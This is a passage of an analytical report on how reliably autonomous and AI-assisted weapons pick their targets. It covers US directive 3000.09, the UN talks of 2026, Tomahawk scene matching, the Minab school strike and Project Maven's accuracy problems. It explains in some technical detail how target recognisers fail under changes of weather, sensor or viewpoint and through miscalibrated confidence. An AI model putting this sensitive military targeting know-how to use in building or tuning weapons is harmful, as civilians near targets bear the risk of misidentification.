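The main American policy on such errors is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive calls a wrong hit an "unintended engagement" and defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

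The directive classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software then tracks them and steers the weapon in. Last-mile targeting of a vehicle that the pilot has marked would normally count as semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank, so a drone that searches for any tank of a given model and attacks it unaided is autonomous.

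The directive counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if their users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the selected targets within its reach. In the table's terms, the crew removes the other vehicles from the calculation by choosing when and where to fire. That protection weakens if a civilian lorry drives into the seeker's view after launch. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives laser-guided ones as an example.

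Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys them. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. A trial against parked, uncovered tanks would not meet that standard if the enemy hides tanks under nets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

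The directive uses "failure" broadly, to include human error, degraded communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. For assessing the risk of a wrong hit, this is more useful than the narrower measure DOT&E used for StormBreaker, because a wrong hit does the same harm even if the fault began in a controller's radio.

After initial operational testing, the service that owns the weapon must test software changes to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. It must also watch for changes in the battlefield that call for new tests. Tests of AI systems must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data, but the need for new tests after every retraining makes quick updates harder.

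Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as those protecting a manned ship from a sudden missile attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

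### The update ordered in 2026 and the missing number

President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update it and required a review every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* dates the order to 5 June, making the deadline 3 September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 edition is still the latest available.

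The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and it adds material on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine also foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

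NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress worry the update will weaken safety rules. The order speeds up adoption, but it also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and for standard methods of testing it. In the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets but insists that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend".

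None of these documents gives a number for that confidence. The 2023 directive makes a Pentagon under secretary oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets none itself. It calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels" and for testing to a standard that fits the consequences of a wrong hit. The June order defines reliability in the usual engineering way but gives no probability. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions, where distribution shift causes failures.

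The directive's lack of a common numerical limit is partly sensible, because one limit could not suit both an interceptor over open sea and a drone over a town. The directive also states that minimising failure doesn't mean never attacking. It could leave the numbers to each weapon's requirements, some of which are secret, as StormBreaker's kill probabilities are. But if neither the directive nor the requirements set a number, reviewers can approve a weapon on weak evidence and call their confidence sufficient. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite mostly clarified the process, adding a flow chart and a working group, and imposed no major new limits.

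### How civil aviation sets its numbers

Civil aviation regulators set the permitted failure rate according to the harm a failure could cause. For large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in 100,000 for one that significantly adds to the crew's workload. Small private aircraft have looser limits.

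In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean worked through this kind of safety assessment for a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Such an aid can fail by giving no guidance, and the pilot then uses other instruments or the view outside. It can also fail by showing the runway in the wrong place without warning, and a pilot who trusts it may follow it. The aviation method sets a stricter limit on the second failure wherever its likely consequences are worse than those of the first.

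The same method would suit terminal guidance. Losing lock over an empty field is like the aid going silent, and locking confidently onto a bus is like the aid showing the runway in the wrong place. A buyer could allow a lost lock in one attack in five but a wrong lock in only one in 10,000, with an even stricter limit on wrong locks for weapons meant for towns. The limits would apply to the whole weapon, so a recogniser with a higher error rate could be acceptable if a pilot or a second sensor reliably caught its mistakes.

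Aviation's methods for proving reliability are harder to apply to weapons. Showing by flight alone, with 90 percent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in ten million hours would take about 23 million hours without a failure. Aviation therefore also relies on evidence about the design, backup systems and strict limits on where a system may operate. Those limits hold because people don't usually try to deceive aircraft systems. An enemy has a strong incentive to make a weapon's recogniser fail, so a failure rate measured before the enemy adapts may not last.

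### The Swedish ALMA test: limits on place and target

Limiting where a weapon may operate can prevent many of the wrong strikes that better software would otherwise have to prevent. In the Swedish ALMA test of January 2026, a drone running NATO-backed AI chose and struck its own target within an area that a person had drawn on a map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Under the American definitions, a drone that chose its own target in this way would be autonomous despite the boundary.

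A single success is weak evidence of the hit rate. The arrangement is more interesting because the choice of boundary affects how often the recogniser's flags are right. If the wider district has one tank per 99 other vehicles, the recogniser in the table is right in 48 percent of its flags. If a commander can draw the boundary around a wood with one tank per nine other vehicles, it is right in 91 percent, without any retraining. To get the same improvement across the whole district, the developers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

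The type of target also matters. Few civilian vehicles look much like a tank, but many look like an army pickup. If adding pickups to the target list raised the rate of wrong flags from 1 percent to 5, the share of flags in the wood that were correct would fall from 91 percent to 67, assuming the same proportion of targets.

Time limits work for a similar reason. Suppose 20 new civilian vehicles pass under a circling drone each minute, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged as a target. The chance of at least one wrong flag is 18 percent after one minute and 63 percent after five. A drone that searches for longer therefore needs a more accurate recogniser to keep the overall risk the same.

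Avoiding wrong targets therefore depends partly on the map, not only on the recogniser. Whoever draws the boundary needs to know what is inside, and that information becomes outdated when refugees take a new road. The drone also needs an accurate position. If jamming shifts its estimated position by 100 metres along one side of a square kilometre, a tenth of the area it searches will lie outside the boundary. A requirement for this kind of weapon should therefore cover the age of the map and the navigation error as well as the recogniser.

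### The UN text and the review conference

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have also considered limits on target, place and time. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Drafts from the talks in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context.

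In September 2026 the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules. The text is not binding, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that they did not settle the legal status of any rules that might follow. In the meantime, existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Even a perfect tank recogniser would meet only part of these duties, because correctly identifying a tank does not settle whether to attack it when it is beside a full bus.

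Much of the argument concerns predictability, which differs from reliability. Suppose two weapons each make a wrong hit in 2 percent of attacks. The first makes nearly all its mistakes at dusk, near farm machinery, and its users know this. The second's mistakes follow no known pattern. A commander can avoid the dangerous cases only with the first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Learned vision makes a ban on unpredictable weapons hard to apply, since engineers cannot tell from a network's weights which objects it will confuse. They would have to test for predictability, and the rules would have to define how predictable a weapon must be.

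The convention's review conference took up the matter in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Ukraine, which uses these technologies in its defence, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

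The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. The final bargaining ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. The conference dropped the demand for an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) attributes this weakened result to Russia's opposition.

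Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and insisted that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

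A treaty would be harder to change than the US directive, which a president can order rewritten in 90 days. But none of the positions reported from Geneva includes a maximum rate of wrong hits, so even a binding treaty might leave each state to decide how reliable a weapon must be. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where one country's objection need not stop the others.

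## The Tomahawk missile: matching a camera image to a known scene

The Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, uses its camera to work out where it is. Software compares the ground below with a stored picture of a place that planners chose in advance. This is a narrower job than picking out a target, which is what software does in most of the weapons discussed at the talks in Geneva. Engineers designed the system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), in the late 1970s, long before learned vision was practical on a weapon. *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)* (Carr and Sobek, 1980) described it as autonomous guidance based on matching areas of ground. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994), by Irani and Christ, two of the system's developers, explains more fully how it works and what can disrupt it.

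### How the missile finds its position

A Tomahawk follows a planned route by inertial guidance: it measures its own movements and adds them up to estimate its position. That estimate drifts, so the missile also needs outside references. One system compares the height of the terrain with a map, another uses satellite navigation, and a third, DSMAC, compares pictures. Irani and Christ call DSMAC the most precise of the three. In 1994 the missile needed it to attack most targets effectively with a conventional warhead.

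After one or more matches, the missile flies to the target's coordinates by inertial guidance. The camera never has to see the target, so DSMAC does not recognise it or hold a lock on it.

Preparation starts weeks or months before the flight with a reconnaissance picture taken from high altitude. A computer redraws the picture as if the camera had looked straight down, blurs away the fine detail, removes differences in average brightness between areas, and turns every point black or white. As the missile nears the scene, its own camera takes a series of pictures, using a strobe light at night, and the onboard processor simplifies them in the same way. It then compares each picture with the stored reconnaissance picture at every possible position and counts the points that match. The position with the most matching points is most likely to be correct.

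Blurring reduces the computation, which grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so an image twice as sharp would take 16 times as long. Blurring also loses little accuracy, because the details of a scene change over the months and Irani and Christ found that they rarely help a match. The useful information is the overall pattern of light and dark across the picture.

A wrong position can get the highest count by chance, so the missile takes several pictures as it crosses the scene. The older version of DSMAC, Block II, takes three in a row and checks whether their positions on the map fit the missile's measured movement. It corrects the missile's position only if at least two fit.

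The newer version, Block IIA, shifts the counts from all the pictures to allow for the missile's movement, then adds them. An invented example shows why this helps. Each picture has 400 independent points. At a wrong position, about half of them agree by luck, giving a count of about 200 with a standard deviation of 10. At the true position, 58 percent agree, giving 232. If the map has 10,000 possible positions, several wrong ones will also reach 232, so a single picture cannot identify the true one. Over nine pictures, the total is 2,088 at the true position and about 1,800 at wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 30, so practically no wrong position will come close.

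### Why matching is easier than recognition

Planners choose the fixed place where the camera image is matched. If a scene looks likely to match badly, they can use another, whereas a recogniser has to work wherever the enemy has parked its vehicles.

Planners also know roughly how the scene will look from the missile. The camera points almost straight down, and onboard instruments measure the missile's height and heading, so the software has to search for little more than the position. To correct test pictures for every error in viewpoint, Irani and Christ had to adjust six quantities, and trying just five values of each would have meant more than 15,000 combinations. They avoided most of that work by relying on the flight instruments and searching in stages. A tank recogniser has to handle a similar range of viewpoints, as well as differences between tanks.

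Scene matching also uses the whole image, so a new shed or a few parked lorries change only a small share of the points it compares. A distant tank may cover so little of the image that one branch hides half the tank.

When targets are rare, most of even a good recogniser's detections can be wrong. This problem hardly arises for the Tomahawk, because if the missile is anywhere near its route, the mapped scene is below it and exactly one position on the map is right. The software has to pick that position, rather than decide whether an object of some type is present.

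Finally, DSMAC can reject a doubtful match because the missile can continue on its earlier position estimate and may reach another scene to match. That estimate keeps drifting, so rejecting a match makes a miss more likely, but accepting a false one could introduce a large error at once. A drone in the last second of a dive has no later scene to use if it rejects a match.

All these advantages depend on knowing the place beforehand. DSMAC can guide a missile towards a building whose coordinates planners already have, but it cannot find a lorry that has moved.

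### Leaves, shadows and changed ground

Matching has its own form of distribution shift, because the stored picture and the missile's pictures come from different cameras, months apart and often in different light. Irani and Christ show two reconnaissance images of a town with many trees, one taken when the trees were in leaf and the other when they were bare. So many points had switched from black to white or white to black that a map made in summer was unlikely to match reliably in winter.

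Snow would probably cause similar trouble, since it can hide the edges of fields and make dark ground bright, but the article does not discuss it.

Shadows are harder to plan for because they move during the day and disappear at night or under high cloud. The standard forecasting software was designed on the assumption that shadows were not a major source of contrast, which Irani and Christ say is often wrong. The best check would be a second picture of the same place without shadows, but planners can seldom get one because a cloud would have to block the sun without blocking the camera. Christ therefore wrote a program that let an analyst blend the shadows into their surroundings by hand and measure how many points changed, a method that Irani and Christ admit is subjective.

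A moving shadow can also shift the best match away from the true position. This error is harder to deal with than a failed match because the consistency check may not catch it. If shadows shift the position estimated from each picture by the same amount in the same direction, the estimates will still fit the missile's movement.

The planners' main defence was to forecast, for each scene, the probability that DSMAC would give a correct position. The forecast accounted for season and time of day, and an analyst then set the conditions under which the missile could use the map. Analysts compared the map with a recent reconnaissance picture at planned intervals and made a new map if the scene had changed too much. Replacing a map affects only that scene, unlike retraining a recogniser.

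Tests showed that the forecasts were useful but rough. One series of test flights in 1991 produced nearly 10,000 pictures, but far fewer independent tests. For one scene, the forecast loss of agreement between picture and map due to errors in viewpoint was 2 percent on average, but the actual loss was 8 percent. The forecasts seemed to offset this error by overstating the loss from system noise, but the two errors may not cancel outside the Florida test site.

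The engineers also compared the forecast agreement with the measured agreement point by point. The forecast never fell below 50 percent, the level expected by chance, but in some areas the measured agreement was zero, meaning every picture showed black where the map had white, or the reverse. On average, measured agreement rose with the forecast, but individual points varied widely.

### What the combat record supports

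The planning system had its first large wartime test in the American strikes on Iraq in 1991. McDonnell Douglas had included the laboratory's forecasting software when it built the system, and planners used a refined version for the strikes. Christ wrote more programs for the war, and both engineers helped analysts judge scenes for which the forecast was marginal.

This shows that the Navy trusted scene matching enough to plan real attacks with it, but not how often the matches succeeded. Irani and Christ write that Block IIA is far better than Block II at finding the right position, but they give no success rate for either and no combat hit rate. They had also helped to build the system they were describing. AGARD repeats a figure of 90 percent for precision weapons in the same war, but that figure covers only munitions dropped by aircraft, not Tomahawks.

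Even from a hit rate for Tomahawks, an outsider could learn little about how reliable DSMAC is. A missile can match every scene correctly and then be lost to enemy fire, or fail to match one and still hit because its earlier position estimate was good enough. An outsider would need to know how many matches the missiles attempted, how many they accepted, and how many of the accepted matches were correct.

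### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawks struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the death toll at 175 or more.

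The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) reports that the school stood on land that had belonged to a neighbouring naval base until 2015. Satellite images suggest that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, which runs the base.

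Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times about several missed chances to correct this. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checking. Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

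These accounts describe an error in choosing the target, not a missile that went astray. As far as anyone has reported, the two Tomahawks arrived where their planners had sent them, and both would probably have counted as successes under a measure such as StormBreaker's free-flight reliability. Test-range trials cannot reveal this kind of error, because the testers supply the coordinates and know what stands there.

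More accurate missiles would not have helped. Suppose planners have the right information about 99 percent of 1,000 targets and the wrong information about the other ten. Missiles that arrive 70 percent of the time will hit about seven of those ten, while missiles that arrive 95 percent of the time will hit nine or ten.

No published finding appears to link scene matching to the strike or to establish whether these two missiles used it. DSMAC could not have warned planners that the building was a school, whether or not the camera image matched its map. If the map had shown the school site from an older picture, the new walls and pitch might have lowered the agreement between map and image enough for the missile to reject the match as doubtful. With a map made from a recent picture, the missile would have matched the scene well and flown on.

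In the officials' account, artificial intelligence was used at an earlier stage, to help staff prepare lists of targets. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Work that used to take hours took several minutes. The officials said that some staff relied on the software too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Their complaint is not about how accurately Maven recognises objects in images. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that the company has since added checks for outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that they have already caught some anomalies.

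The official findings are still incomplete. Within a week of the strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By 11 March, news organisations were reporting a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake by using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

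In September a UN fact-finding mission examined this strike and another on the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

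By October, the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release, at least to lawmakers. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

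## Two American recognition systems whose accuracy fell in unfamiliar conditions

Scene matching works because planners know in advance which place the missile's camera will photograph. A recogniser has to work on pictures nobody has taken yet, and its developers can only estimate how closely they will resemble the training pictures. Accuracy can fall far when the resemblance is poor, as it did with an experimental US Air Force recogniser and with Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding military objects in images.

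The Air Force was testing whether software could recognise missiles in sensor data, and Maven marks possible targets on a screen for people to check. Neither was a seeker, but a seeker that has to recognise its target depends on the same kind of software. It has only seconds to use that software, and often nobody is there to catch a mistake.

### The Air Force test of 2021

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test publicly in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second set at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90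 percent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and didn't think the result was a reason to give up on AI for finding targets.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". Nobody can tell from Simpson's account which of the three lowered the accuracy. Two sensors, two angles and either one missile or several make eight combinations, of which he described only two. If the recogniser had done well on slanted pictures from the new sensor, for example, the engineers would have known that they mainly needed more overhead pictures.

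The Air Force does not appear to have published the number of pictures, the kinds of sensor, the network's design or its accuracy on the first set, so the size of the drop is unknown. The 90 percent figure was the recogniser's confidence, not its earlier accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson spoke only of a test with data from a second sensor.

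"25 percent accurate" could refer to either precision or recall. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes precision, the share of the software's detections that are correct, from recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose the pictures contain 100 missiles and the recogniser marks 28 objects, of which 25 are missiles. Its recall is 25 percent but its precision is 89 percent, so a confidence of 90 percent would be about right. If it marks 100 objects and 25 are missiles, both figures are 25 percent and a confidence of 90 percent is far too high. Simpson called the recogniser "confidently wrong", so he probably meant precision.

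### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, the software that helped staff prepare target lists for the strikes on Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as a decision-support system that also sends strike requests up the chain of command. Defense One (2021) reported that in an October 2021 exercise, an F-35 was to drop two live GBU-32 bombs on range targets that the software had selected. The GBU-32 flies to coordinates by satellite navigation, so even in that exercise Maven's image recognition had no part in the final seconds of the bombs' flight.

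Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and later accounts report them differently. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article in the Kyiv Independent, says soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to "objects" instead of tanks, and attributes the human score to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that helped develop the system. Air Force Times credits the figures to Pentagon data and puts Maven below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

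None of the three includes the tester's name, the test date, or the number of images. If Maven identified 12 of 20 tanks, the method used for StormBreaker gives a 95 percent interval of 36 to 81 percent. If it identified 60 of 100, the interval is 50 to 70 percent. The figures also leave out false alarms, so they don't show how often Maven marked a tractor as a tank.

The mix of weather in the test matters just as much. If Maven scored 30 percent on snowy images and 60 percent overall, its score on the other images depends on how many were snowy. It would be 67.5 percent if a fifth of the test images were snowy, and 90 percent if half were. The same overall score could describe a mediocre recogniser or a good one tested on many snowy images. Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts overall, but the accounts give no human score for snow, where people may also do worse.

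No newer overall figure appears to be public. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The book does give an earlier figure: more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when special operations troops first used it on drone video in Somalia. During one raid, however, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

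*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in early 2022 Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. American staff collected more satellite images, pressed technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv. This fits the remark in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere.

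After those early problems, the 18th Airborne Corps sometimes passed 70 possible targets a day to Ukraine with Maven's help, and on one day it passed 267, according to Kraus. An imperfect recogniser can thus be very useful to people who check its output, though these counts don't measure how many of its suggestions were right. The checking can also become hurried. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

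Maven has come closest to doing a seeker's job in an attempt to put its algorithms on attack drones. Engineers trained them on a large collection of images of Chinese ships, and in demonstrations they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones. The problems included recognition errors, late delivery of the algorithms, and some drone makers' preference for their own. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson gives an example of an unfamiliar picture, saying that spray on a small boat's camera lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

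### Why a network depends on features that do not carry over

A network can come to rely on the background instead of the target. Suppose a recogniser could tell tanks from lorries by either the shape of the hull or the ground around the vehicle. The hull gives the right answer in 90 percent of pictures everywhere. The ground gives the right answer in 97 percent of the training pictures, because photographers took most of the tank pictures on a sandy range and most of the lorry pictures on roads. Training will favour the ground, since it produces fewer errors. At a front where both kinds of vehicle drive through the same mud, the recogniser's accuracy falls to 50 percent, though one that used the hull would still score 90.

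Testing the recogniser on pictures held back from training doesn't reveal the problem if they come from the same range and the same roads, because it will score about 97 percent on those too.

Real networks combine many clues, but experiments have found the same weakness. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer was one of the two, people went by shape about 96 percent of the time, and a standard network about 22 percent. Texture is a useful clue, but it becomes unreliable when mud, snow or a different camera changes it.

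Viewpoint can also change a target's apparent shape. An upright missile 10 metres tall shows about 8.7 metres of its length to a camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizontal. At 85 degrees it shows less than one metre and looks roughly like a disc. Simpson did not say whether the missiles in the Air Force test were upright. Their launch vehicles would also have looked different from above, with the roof in view and the wheels and sides hidden.

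Changing the type of sensor can reverse light and dark in an image. An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a dark green lorry looks dark in sunshine. An infrared camera records heat, so the same lorry may look bright after a drive but darker than the ground around it some hours later on a clear night. Two cameras of the same type can also differ in sharpness, noise and compression, and a cheap one may capture the target in only a few pixels.

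Fog weakens the contrast between the target and its background. A standard approximation is:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d / V)

Here d is the distance to the target, and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5 percent of the contrast is left. If visibility is 1,000 metres, 22 percent of the contrast remains at 500 metres and 74 percent at 100 metres. The picture improves as a weapon approaches, but perhaps too late. Half the contrast remains at about 230 metres, where a drone flying at 50 metres a second has less than five seconds left before impact and a missile flying at 250 metres a second has less than one. Software can increase the remaining contrast, but doing so also amplifies the camera's noise.

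Snow can hide a vehicle's roof and tracks, and summer leaves can cover half of it, so the seasons change the target's appearance as well as the background. Moving a recogniser from a desert to a Ukrainian winter changes the weather, the plants, the height of the sun and the kinds of vehicle all at once, so its developers cannot predict how well it will work by adding up the effects measured in separate tests. An enemy can also change the image on purpose.

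### How much accuracy networks lose in controlled tests

Researchers can separate these effects by starting with pictures that a network handles well and changing one thing at a time. Most such tests use civilian pictures. They show how this kind of software fails, but not how often a particular weapon would miss.

Testers usually score detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture, by average precision. They compare each box with one drawn by a person, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes ten pixels square, one shifted three pixels sideways from the other, share 70 pixels out of 130, or 54 percent. The detector's box would count as correct under the common threshold of 50 percent but not under one of 75 percent. The testers then gradually lower the confidence a detector must have in a box for it to count. This raises recall, the share of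 objects found, and usually lowers precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Average precision is the average of the precision over the whole range, so a score of 36 out of 100 doesn't mean that 36 percent of the detector's answers are right.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, digitally added 15 kinds of damage to ordinary photographs, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths. The objects in the photographs stayed the same. On average, the damage lowered a widely used detector's score from about 36 to 18 on everyday scenes and from about 36 to 12 on street scenes photographed from a car. Digital fog is simpler than real fog, however, and a real storm may damage a picture in several ways at once.

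Changes in viewpoint and background can lower accuracy as much. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects, such as chairs and hammers, at home in unusual positions, from specified angles and in specified rooms. Networks trained on ImageNet, the most widely used collection of labelled photographs, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet's own test set. People had no great difficulty recognising the objects.

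In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify buildings and land use in satellite images, then tested them on images taken several years later. Average accuracy was about 53 percent, but it was about 32 percent in the region where the networks did worst. A buyer who asked only for the average would not know that the software was wrong about two-thirds of the time in one region where it had to work.

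These tests date from 2019 to 2021, and newer networks score higher on many of them, so the old results are more useful for explaining the problem than for estimating its current size. But the problem persists. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson about the Pentagon's current systems, reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

### Ninety percent confident and 25 percent right

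Going by Simpson's figures, the Air Force recogniser seems to have been badly calibrated. If it gave 100 answers, all scored at 0.9, and 25 were right, its confidence was 65 percentage points too high. If the answers were independent, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A calibrated recogniser would get 90 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and 25 is more than 21 standard deviations below that average.

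The gap is possible because of how the software calculates confidence. In a common design, the network gives every category on its list a raw score, z. The software then turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in a category = e^(z for that category) / sum of e^z over all categories

If the raw scores are 4 for a missile, 1 for a lorry and 1 for background, the confidence in "missile" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.91. This figure compares the categories with one another and does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. A fuel tanker seen from above could get the same raw scores if its long, pale outline matched patterns the network associates with missiles.

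Training also tends to raise confidence. Even after the network gets an answer right, the penalty keeps shrinking as its confidence in that answer approaches 1, so further training can increase confidence without increasing accuracy.

Designers often use a confidence cut-off to guard against wrong targets. Suppose they chose 0.8 because nearly all the answers above it were right in earlier tests. In the example, all 100 answers pass, and 75 of them are wrong. If the designers raise the cut-off to 0.95, none pass and the weapon never attacks.

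Scores normally vary from picture to picture, so a higher cut-off can help if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The table shows two ways a cut-off might keep 35 of the 100 answers.

| Cut-off | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Keeps 35, and right answers tend to score higher | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Keeps 35, and right and wrong answers score alike | 9 | 26 | 26% |

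Simpson did not report the spread of scores, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which of the lower rows is closer to his case. Neither result would be acceptable for a weapon used near civilians.

Karlson and colleagues fed a detector's output to a simulated gun turret aiming at stationary targets between 500 and 3,000 metres away, and found that confidence scores were one of several measures that predicted its accuracy. The study used only one detector and one simulated turret, and it doesn't show that the scores would remain useful after a change of sensor or weather.

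This failure adds to the one caused by rare targets, which occurs even when the pictures are familiar. A weapon in combat may face both problems at once, so testers would have to check its scores on realistic traffic in each kind of condition.

### Wider training data and synthetic images

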